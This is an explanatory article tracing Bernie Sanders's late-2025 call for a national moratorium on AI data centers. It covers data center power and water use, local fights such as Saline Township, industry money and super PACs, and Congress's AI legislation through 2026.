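# Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new AI data centers

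## What was being built, and who was objecting, before Sanders spoke?

On 16 December 2025 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, the sites full of computers where companies train and run artificial intelligence. A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Sanders appears to have been the first member of Congress to call for one nationally. He cited job losses, the billionaires leading AI development and the lack of serious debate in Congress. A bill followed in March 2026, and during that year states and towns tried halts of their own.

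### What an AI data center is

A data center is a building that houses rows of servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Data centers have been around for decades, and email and online photo albums depend on them. AI data centers differ mainly in using more power in a given space, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

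Servers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts. An Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it runs racks at about 140 kilowatts at its Fairwater site near Atlanta.

Racks like these are still rare. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators around the world for the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*. The typical rack averaged just under 9 kilowatts, and more than 80% of operators had no rack above 30 kilowatts. A year later Bizo and Davis, also of the Uptime Institute, found that 13% had at least one rack of 50 kilowatts or more, up from 10%. So most data centers are not AI data centers in this sense, and a moratorium could use power per rack to halt one kind and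 spare the other.

Fans and air conditioning can cool a 10-kilowatt rack but not a 100-kilowatt one, so AI data centers use liquid cooling. Coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips, picks up their heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the hall. The operator then commonly uses either an evaporative tower or an air-cooled chiller. The tower removes heat by evaporating water, so it needs a steady supply. The chiller blows outside air over refrigerator coils and loses far less water. Two sites with the same computers can therefore have very different effects on the local water supply. Microsoft says the first fill of Fairwater's closed loop took as much water as 20 homes use in a year and should last six years or more.

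The industry measures a data center's size in units of power. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Donnellan and colleagues count data centers of 20 megawatts or more among the larger ones. The campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, should reach 1.2 gigawatts, 60 times that threshold. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $32 billion and its electricity needs at about those of Seattle. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record size for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

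AI data centers are so large because training a model means passing an enormous quantity of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers along the way. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 500 trillion trillion operations to train its model Grok 4. A 2024 iPad Pro, which can do 38 trillion operations a second, would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. To finish in a reasonable time, developers split the work among many chips (for Grok 4, the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s). The chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together. Microsoft stacked Fairwater's racks on two floors to shorten the cables. The compute, or computing power, used to train the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

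Running a finished model also takes compute every time someone asks it a question. The distance between the user and the data center hardly matters. Epoch AI estimates that a signal travels from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a 1,000-word answer takes around ten seconds to generate. So companies can build data centers almost anywhere with enough power and land, and they have increasingly chosen farmland.

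### How much was going up in late 2025

The federal government does not require data centers to register, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*, so every total depends on who did the counting. When Sanders spoke, the figure in the news was more than 4,000 sites operating and nearly 3,000 more planned or under construction. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) reported that figure, which came from two industry-side groups, the American Edge Project and the Technology Councils of North America.

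That figure is probably too high. The two groups listed 663 operating sites in Virginia and 405 in Texas. In October, Pew had found 643 and 395, including unbuilt sites, using an industry database called Data Center Map. When Pew Research Center (2026) separated operating sites from planned ones in February, Virginia had 398 operating and 287 planned, and Texas had 296 and 170. The two groups seem to have counted some unbuilt sites as operating and then added the planned sites to that total, though a difference in method could also explain the gap. By either count, the country was planning a very large expansion.

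Both counts also mix AI data centers with ordinary ones, and so do most electricity figures. Pew cites an International Energy Agency estimate that US data centers of all kinds used 183 terawatt-hours (183 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, more than 4% of the country's electricity. Epoch AI puts the AI share much lower, at about 5 gigawatts, or 1% of US power, but expects it to reach 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Nationally, then, the complaint about AI's electricity use in late 2025 was mostly about future demand. In Virginia, however, data centers of all kinds already used about 26% of the state's electricity in 2023.

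The site counts also greatly understate how concentrated AI computing is. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that thirteen large US data centers held about 15% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

Most of the money came from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers. At the end of October 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $380 billion on capital projects that year, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). Bloomberg's later tally, cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), was $359 billion for 2025, with about $650 billion expected for 2026. A decade earlier, the four had spent $31 billion. These figures cover all capital spending. Epoch AI (2025) thought total investment in AI data centers alone could pass $300 billion by the end of the year,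 or around 1% of US GDP, a larger share than the Apollo program took at its peak.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was building on the same scale through Stargate, its program with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. By 30 October, the partners had planned over 8 gigawatts of capacity and more than $450 billion in spending over three years, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025).

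The federal government was helping the industry. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centers, and in December he signed another against state AI laws. Many states also offered tax breaks or faster permits, hoping for construction jobs and local revenue.

### The objections

Data center construction was shifting from urban to rural areas. Pew Research Center found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39% of the planned sites are in counties that have no data centers.

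Saline Township, a farming community of under 3,000 people in southeastern Michigan, became one of the best-known cases. The developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt campus that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The planning commission said no, and in September 2025 the township board did too, by four votes to one. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued.

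According to Goldman (2026), in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans for a giant OpenAI-Oracle data center*, the township's lawyers then advised the board to settle. Michigan law doesn't let a township shut out a legitimate land use altogether, and Saline had no industrial land where a data center could go. The township's insurer would cover only a limited amount of its legal defense. Township clerk Kelly Marion, the only board member who had voted for the plans, feared that a defeat would leave homeowners with tax bills in the tens of thousands of dollars. The board signed a settlement within weeks. The township, which has an annual budget of roughly $1 million, got about $14 million in benefits, along with limits on noise, water use and expansion. Construction began in November.

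On 1 December dozens of residents protested in the nearby city of Saline, chanting "No secret deals", as Michigan Public reported in *Saline residents protest data center project, chant “no secret deals”* (2025). They were protesting against DTE, the electric utility, which had asked state regulators to approve its power contracts without the usual public hearings. One woman said that her power already failed 10 to 15 times a year. Others worried about their bills, and a neighbor told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that she feared for her well. DTE said that it did not expect the project to raise rates, and OpenAI promised closed-loop cooling and said that the project would pay for any grid upgrades. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, had courted the project and promoted it as the largest investment in Michigan's history. In *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle,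 & Related Digital* (2025), she cited 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on site and 1,500 more in the surrounding county.

Not every town had the same outcome as Saline. The city council of Peculiar, Missouri, turned down a data center in September 2024, and the project did not go ahead. But a local vote was an unreliable way to stop a data center, because state law decides how much a town may refuse and a small town can rarely afford to contest those limits in court. People who wanted a more reliable way to block data centers had reason to look to higher levels of government.

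The dispute also crossed party lines. On the day Sanders called for his moratorium, Michigan's Democratic attorney general, Dana Nessel, spoke at a rally against the Saline project, which the state's Democratic governor had championed. Anthony Hudson, a Republican candidate for governor, agreed with her, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was planning restrictions, according to Axios' *Democrats target data centers in AI fight*.

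Environmental groups had called for a national moratorium before Sanders did. Food & Water Watch says in *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) that it was probably the first national organization to call for a full moratorium, in October 2025. On 8 December it sent Congress an open letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), backed by more than 230 organizations. They wanted to halt the approval and construction of all new data centers, including those for cryptocurrency, "until adequate regulations can be enacted", but did not specify what would count as adequate.

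The signers first objected to data centers' use of electricity and water. They wrote that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, the sites would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. They then cited fossil fuels and the price of power, which they blamed largely on data centers, although Pew also points to utilities replacing aging equipment. Last, they warned of job losses, citing one AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

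Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth signed the letter, and so did Our Revolution, the political group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. About fifty of the state organizations that signed were from New York, two were from Michigan and one was from Virginia, the state with the most data centers in the country. An established network of environmental and progressive groups backed the letter, but the people then protesting in places like Saline were mostly not among the signers.

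### Sanders before December 2025

Sanders came to the subject through labor issues. He is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and in 2025 he was their senior member on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. His two runs for the Democratic presidential nomination also gave him a far larger audience than most senators have.

Sanders's earlier proposals on AI aimed to share out its gains. In 2023 he argued that workers who use AI should get a four-day week, and in October 2025 he called for a "robot tax" on corporations that use it. Both proposals appear in The Spectator Australia's *Inside the Democrats’ AI skepticism* (2026), which calls the moratorium "deeply unrealistic". Also in October 2025, he released a report on AI warning that nearly 100 million jobs could disappear within a decade.

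On 18 November, Sanders interviewed Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University in Washington. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, is one of the best-known people warning about its dangers. Sanders argued that AI was deepening inequality and getting too little attention from policymakers. According to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, both men wanted caution and regulation but treated AI's arrival as inevitable. A tax or a shorter working week is consistent with that view, since either would let construction continue while changing who benefits.

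## What did Sanders call for, and when?

Soon after the Georgetown event, Sanders published an op-ed in the Guardian, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, that contained most of what he would say about AI over the next three months. He asked seven questions about who should be in charge of the move to AI, what it will do to jobs, to democracy and privacy, to the way people relate to each other, to the environment, and to war, and whether humans could lose control of it. He called his discussion with Hinton recent and said his October jobs report came out last month, so the op-ed must date from the second half of November 2025.

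Sanders promised Congress "a very specific set of recommendations" but had not yet made any. On data centers, he only asked how continued construction would affect the environment.

### 10 December: two projects

On 10 December, two days after the environmental groups' letter to Congress, Sanders posted a video on X about OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Meta's data center in Louisiana. The Abilene campus would use as much electricity as 750,000 homes and the Louisiana data center as much as 1.2 million, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Champions Those Fighting Back Against Water-Sucking, Energy-Draining, Cost-Boosting Data Centers*.

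Those figures and some of the sentences had already appeared in the op-ed. The electricity figure for Abilene is, if anything, low. At roughly a kilowatt per home, a 1.2-gigawatt campus would use as much electricity as about a million homes. The op-ed's cost figure of $165 billion is less plausible, because it is about five times Epoch AI's estimate and Sanders did not explain it. He may have been counting more than the campus itself.

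He complained that day, much as the protesters in Saline had, about higher electric bills, scarce water and damage to the local environment. He praised residents who had spoken out and urged them to keep pressing local, state and federal leaders. "Americans must fight back against billionaires who put profits over people," he said. Common Dreams does not report any call for a moratorium. He was encouraging people to fight data centers one site at a time, which often fails, as it just had in Saline.

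### 16 December: the first call for a moratorium

Sanders called for the moratorium the following Tuesday, in a four-minute video on his Senate office's X account. He wrote in the post that he would push for a moratorium on "the construction of data centers" behind what he called an "unregulated sprint" to build and release AI. The next morning, Davidson (2025) wrote in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that Sanders was likely the first member of Congress to endorse a national halt.

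Sanders opened the video by calling AI and robotics "the most transformative technologies in the history of humanity". Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* lists the three points he made next.

He first said that the people pushing AI so hard were the wealthiest on Earth, and he named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. He did not think these men were "staying up nights worrying" about working families. Wilkins quotes him in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers* as saying that they wanted "even more wealth, and even more power".

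Sanders then turned to workers. He quoted Musk's prediction that AI and robots would "replace all jobs" and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things". If AI did eliminate millions of jobs, he asked, "how will people survive if they have no income?" He said very few members of Congress were seriously thinking about this. The argument only works if Musk and Gates are at least partly right, and people who have invested in a technology have reasons to exaggerate its power. But quoting them was shrewd, because AI's backers can't easily call a prediction from their own side alarmist.

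Sanders's third point was that millions of kids were becoming isolated from real relationships and "getting their emotional support from AI". He asked viewers to imagine people spending virtually all their time "with devices instead of people", and said he did not want that kind of future.

Sanders seems to have proposed the moratorium only at the end. He said that AI was moving very quickly "and we need to slow it down", and that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up" and help ensure that everyone benefited. CASSE's *Sanders Proposes Moratorium on AI Data Centers* also quotes him as saying that "we need all of our people involved in determining the future of AI".

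In his three points, Sanders objected to how fast AI was moving and who was in charge of it, not to the data centers themselves, but construction was something the government could stop. His argument therefore assumes that fewer new data centers would slow AI and that Congress would use the extra time well. He doesn't appear to have defended either claim in the video. A moratorium would give Congress time to pass other laws, but would not by itself help a laid-off worker or a lonely child, and he doesn't seem to have said which laws he had in mind.

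Sanders did not repeat the complaints he had made six days earlier. Davidson noticed that he did not mention the climate, and the fuller accounts of the video do not quote him on electric bills or water either. In another video, on Sanders's personal X account, Simon Rosenblum-Larson, an organizer with Friends of Bernie Sanders, talked about soaring bills, heavy water use and how few jobs data centers bring to the places that host them. The accompanying post also called for a moratorium and said that over two years AI data centers would produce the same emissions as driving more than 300 billion miles. WRE News reported on both videos but did not date the second.

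### 28 December: the CNN interview

Sanders raised the moratorium again on 28 December, on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). The host, Jake Tapper, devoted the whole hour to AI and had just interviewed Hinton.

When asked what he feared most, Sanders again raised his concerns about billionaires, jobs and children. He then added a fear from the op-ed, that AI would soon be smarter than human beings. He said the "science fiction fear of A.I. running the world" was not as outrageous as people may have thought. Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that about a year later Sanders was asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

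Tapper then played a clip of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying people would need to adapt to AI. "Right, while they make huge amounts of money," Sanders said. He complained that data centers were sprouting all over the country and raising electric bills, and said the country needed to be "thinking seriously about a moratorium on these data centers". He added that AI had to slow down, and that "one way to do it would probably be a moratorium on data centers".

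On CNN, Sanders suggested thinking about a moratorium and called it "probably" one way to slow AI. This was softer than his wording on 16 December, when he wrote that he would push for one, but I wouldn't read much into the change.

When Tapper referred back to the moratorium on CNN, Sanders simply said "Yes", and within three weeks he was promising a bill. His complaint about Congress had also become stronger. In the video, he said that very few members were seriously thinking about mass unemployment, but on CNN he said that there had not been "one serious word of discussion" about it.

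Sanders also suggested how he would use the extra time. When Tapper said that the CEOs would accuse him of stifling innovation, Sanders replied that technology had good and bad sides and must serve to improve human life. He wanted workers to have a shorter week at the same pay if AI made them much more productive. Those who lost their jobs to it would still need health care, which he wanted to guarantee to everyone. He also called for a vigorous study of AI's effects on mental health. Congress could do all of this without stopping construction, but a halt might give it more time to act before the job losses he expected.

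Sanders blamed money for much of the inaction in Congress. He said Musk had spent over $270 million to elect Trump, and that the industry was now funding super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to prevent regulation. When Tapper asked whether a bipartisan majority would ever take significant action, Sanders said he didn't know.

Sanders had already called for a moratorium in the video of 16 December, although some coverage gives the impression that he first did so in the CNN interview. Bowden's report on the interview for the Independent, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, does not mention the video. Its headline also overstates his demand, because companies could keep developing AI in existing data centers under a moratorium on new ones.

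### January 2026: a bill on the way

Some January coverage made the call look newer than it was. On 6 January, Tech Newsday's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause on new AI data centers* (2026) cited "a recent post on X" in which Sanders said he wanted AI to serve more than "just the 1 percent". That matches his post of 16 December, three weeks earlier.

There is no trace of a separate January video by Sanders. The Rosenblum-Larson video could date from that month, but Sanders did not present it. There is also no trace of him using a slogan about pausing. Headline writers liked the word "pause", while Sanders talked about a moratorium and about slowing things down.

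In mid-January, Sanders told Business Insider that he now planned to introduce a bill, according to a repost of its article, News Controller's *Bernie Sanders's AI data center pause isn't catching on in Congress yet* (2026). He said there were "enormous issues for our economy and for our democracy" to deal with, and "I feel we're not ready to do that". As the headline suggests, few of his colleagues had joined him.

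| Date | What he asked for | Reasons he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025, video | That Americans "fight back"; no reported call for a moratorium | Electric bills, water, the local environment, billionaires' profits |
| 16 December 2025, video and post | "I will be pushing for a moratorium" | Billionaires' control of AI, job losses, children's isolation, too little thought in Congress |
| 28 December 2025, CNN | "thinking seriously about a moratorium", which was "probably" one way to slow AI | The same four, plus electric bills, AI smarter than humans and the industry's political spending |
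| Mid-January 2026, Business Insider | A moratorium, with a bill to follow soon | Issues for the economy and democracy that the country was not ready to handle |

### What the call left open

Sanders had not said how long the moratorium should last. CASSE took him to mean a slowdown rather than a permanent shutdown, which fits his wording, but a slowdown could last six months or ten years. A developer might wait out a short halt but abandon a project during a long one.

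He had not said which data centers it would cover either. In his post he singled out the ones behind the AI "sprint", which describes their purpose. Many data centers do AI work alongside other work, so a law would need a criterion that an inspector could measure. He gave a hint of the scale he had in mind in his op-ed, where he described a data center that uses more electricity than 80,000 homes as "relatively small". That is around 80 megawatts, four times the Uptime Institute's cutoff for a larger data center.

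It was unclear whether the moratorium would apply to the projects already under construction in Abilene, Louisiana and Saline. In his 16 December post, Sanders wrote of "the construction of data centers", which could include all three, but the post on his personal account was about "new" ones, which might exclude them. He also had not said whether a company could expand an existing site. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in December that Sanders would block even data centers that generated their own power. Sanders had neither mentioned an exemption for them nor ruled one out.

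The biggest gap in Sanders's call was the lack of a clear condition for ending the moratorium. No one can check when "a chance to catch up" has been met. The environmental groups' condition, "adequate regulations", had the same problem, but it at least tied the end of their halt to new rules. In February, San José Spotlight (2026) described Sanders's position as a moratorium until political leaders and the public better understood AI's long-term effects, which is no easier to check.

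His bill specified much of this in March. Before then, people arguing about the moratorium could have had quite different policies in mind. According to Mother Jones (2026), the bill calls for an open-ended halt that also covers upgrades, and it defines AI data centers by physical measures such as energy load. In June he told the Senate that the halt would last until the country had met three conditions, on safety, workers' share of the gains, and harm to communities (Congressional Record, 2026).

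### February 2026: Stanford with Ro Khanna

In February Sanders took the idea to California. In Los Angeles he helped launch a campaign for a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. He then went to Silicon Valley, where he met senior leaders of tech companies with Ro Khanna, the progressive Democrat who represents much of the area in the House. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’* that they would not say whom they had met.

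On the evening of 20 February, they spoke to more than 1,000 people at a Stanford University event titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?" Sanders asked whether billionaires such as Musk, Zuckerberg and Thiel were working for humanity, as they often claim. "I know these guys," he said, according to 48 Hills' *Bernie Sanders talks about AI—and the billionaires who control it* (2026). "I don't think so."

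Sanders said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, and again called for a moratorium, this time to "slow down the revolution and protect workers". Much of the rest was familiar, but some was new. He asked how the country would pay for Medicare and Social Security if AI wiped out tens of millions of jobs and the taxes those workers pay. He warned about deepfakes, convincing fake images and videos of real people, and said he had been the subject of some. He got a laugh by describing a Washington restaurant's Valentine's Day special for people and their "AI buddies", then said that many people really were coming to depend on AI for emotional support.

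Some of his listeners had other reasons to want a moratorium. Eva Jones, a student, planned to work as a hydrologist on the Columbia River, where Google has data centers. She told The Stanford Daily that the call was "really personal" to her (*Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality*, 2026). Another student came from West Virginia, which is quickly attracting data centers. Sanders told him to go home and help build a political movement.

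Khanna agreed with Sanders about the billionaires but not about the moratorium. He wanted to "steer" AI and offered seven principles, including that AI should add to what workers can do and that workers should share in the gains. For data centers he favored what he called the Singapore model, with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient water use. He told San José Spotlight that tech companies should pay for any strain they put on local infrastructure. A company that met Khanna's conditions could build straight away, while under Sanders's approach it would have to wait for Congress. By August Khanna had moved partway toward Sanders, telling Axios that he supported a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

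Three days after the Stanford event, Denver's mayor announced a moratorium for the city, and Sanders welcomed it in a statement. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he wrote that people had seen the idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite" when he first proposed it. This time he combined the local and national arguments, starting with land, water and electricity costs and moving on to jobs, the risk of AI escaping human control, and the power of billionaires. He also dropped the "probably" he had used on CNN, writing, "We need a federal moratorium on AI data centers."

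## Do billionaires drive AI development, and had Congress failed to debate it?

Sanders was largely right that a few very rich men control much of AI development, though he exaggerated how much of their own money they had put in. He was wrong that Congress had not discussed AI. By December 2025 it had held hearings on AI for years, including on jobs, but had passed very little legislation.

### Who pays, and who decides

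On CNN, Sanders said Elon Musk and Bill Gates were both putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, but neither had. Gates's whole fortune was around $100 billion, and he had left Microsoft's board in 2020. Musk's company xAI had raised tens of billions, much of it from other investors. The larger sums came from companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $359 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly using cash from their existing businesses.

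The companies had also started to borrow heavily. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion at the end of October. Earlier in October, Meta had brought in outside investors for its Louisiana data center, which Sanders later criticized along with OpenAI's Abilene campus. Meta kept 20% of the venture that owns the site. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took the other 80% and raised part of the money by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and others. Firms like these invest on behalf of pension funds and insurers, so some retirees may have a small indirect stake in the project without knowing it.

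Ordinary savers also own shares in the four companies through index funds. Vanguard and BlackRock, which run these funds for millions of people, are among the largest shareholders in all four. But most of the gains go to people who are already well off, because the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the stock that households hold, according to Federal Reserve data.

Shareholders do not always have much say in how a company is run. Meta has two classes of stock, and Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the class that carries ten votes a share. In 2025 he owned about 13% of the company but controlled about 61% of the votes. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for one vote per share, and he has outvoted them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at Alphabet through a similar arrangement. Musk runs SpaceX, which now owns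 xAI.

The description fits other companies less well. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Jeff Bezos, whom Sanders also named on CNN, owns less than a tenth of Amazon and stepped down as its chief executive in 2021. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Peter Thiel is an odd choice for a complaint about data centers, since his company Palantir mainly builds AI systems for businesses and government agencies.

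Mark Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can decide more or less alone how much the company builds, while executives at Microsoft or Amazon need their boards and shareholders to go along. A moratorium would limit what all three companies could build, but it wouldn't change Zuckerberg's share of the votes.

### Musk's $270 million and the AI super PACs

Sanders said on CNN that Musk spent over $270 million to elect Trump, which is about right for Musk's total election spending. News organizations that reviewed federal filings in December 2024 counted roughly $277 million, but this included support for Republican congressional candidates, so Musk spent somewhat less on Trump alone. Musk also had many reasons besides AI to want Trump elected.

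Spending by the AI industry's own super PACs is a better test of Sanders's argument than Musk's spending. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million from these super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, less than a third of what Musk alone spent two years earlier.

The biggest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's spending tracker, lists $80.8 million in donations, of which $75 million came from four people: venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network has announced a higher total of more than $140 million,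 including affiliated groups. One of those affiliates is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, which may explain part of the gap.

Sanders complained that the industry's super PACs were out to prevent regulation, but he left out Public First, a large network that has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Public First and the other large network, Leading the Future, fought hardest in June 2026, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

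After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race was nearly $5 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future put most of its other general election money into safe seats. Money spent there can't change who wins, but White argues that it rewards friendly lawmakers or buys their loyalty. The network's poor results in close races therefore don't prove that its money had no effect in Congress.

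Companies also spend on lobbying and state politics. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that Meta also put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting another $65 million into two more, one for each party.

When Tapper asked Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama who appeared on CNN after Sanders, whether she thought the companies' money was affecting legislation, she answered, "I do. I do. I do." The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and argues that the industry's early gifts to Trump brought it clear policy benefits. But donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, so a friendly policy after a donation doesn't show that the donation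 bought it. The super PACs can't explain much of Congress's inaction before Sanders spoke, because Leading the Future was only four months old. Lobbying is a more plausible cause of that inaction.

### What Congress had done by the end of 2025

Sanders was wrong to say on CNN that Congress had not had one serious word of discussion about AI taking people's jobs and incomes. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI, one of them about the workforce. Musk, Zuckerberg and Gates came to the first. That October a subcommittee of the Senate labor committee, which Sanders then chaired, held a hearing on AI and the future of work. In November 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Sanders could fairly have said that Congress had no plan for how people would live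 without wages. None of these efforts settled that question, and the Hawley–Warner bill would only have collected data.

Members of Congress had also discussed AI's other effects. In September 2025, senators heard from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Britt was co-sponsoring the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill to protect minors from chatbots. The week Sanders first called for a moratorium, Elizabeth Warren and two other Democratic senators wrote to seven data center companies demanding details of their construction plans and deals with utilities, Axios reported.

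Congress held far more hearings on AI than it passed laws. The clearest exception was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish people's intimate images without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. But even modest bipartisan bills tended to stall. In February, Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI legislation, listed two of them as introduced but not advanced. One would ban using AI to impersonate people for fraud, and the other would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications.

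Britt described the problem better than Sanders did. "We have been talking about this for years," she said of the harm to children, and asked how many more parents would have to testify before Congress passed something.

### The fight over state laws

The most important AI debate in Congress in 2025 was about whether states could regulate AI. Meanwhile, California, New York and Michigan were considering bills to make the largest AI developers publish plans for managing serious risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's bill became law in September and New York's in December.

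Many Republicans in Congress wanted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters also called this a moratorium, though it would have halted state laws, not construction. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of budget bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee made the ban a condition on federal money. States would have had to comply to get grants from a large broadband program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

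Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December, five days before Sanders first called for a moratorium. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a bill to preempt state AI laws, but one that would generally leave alone state rules on child safety and data center infrastructure. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them. Tapper nonetheless said on CNN that Trump had "just blocked" states from regulating AI, and Sanders agreed.

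Congress had debated AI. Lawmakers argued for months about state laws, and many of them sincerely feared that strict rules would hold back American companies. Light regulation was much more clearly the White House's choice than Congress's, although defenders of the industry could argue in reply to Sanders that Congress had chosen it too. Congress had not passed any national framework, light or strict, and when senators voted directly on whether to stop states from regulating AI, nearly all of them refused. Most bills die without a vote, so a bill's failure doesn't show that a majority opposed it.

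### What changed in 2026

Congress grew more interested in AI regulation during 2026, partly because the models became more alarming. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock writes that until then the Trump administration had mostly dismissed the security risks and tried to override state laws.

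In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal plan so far for the most advanced models, but that it preempted state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI.

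Congress still didn't pass much AI legislation. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the end of the month, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies, a few weeks after calling warnings about AI safety a "hoax". The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

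By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three much stronger proposals for frontier AI, the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would preempt stronger state laws, whereas the leading proposals in Congress about eighteen months earlier would have barred state regulation for ten years.

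| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
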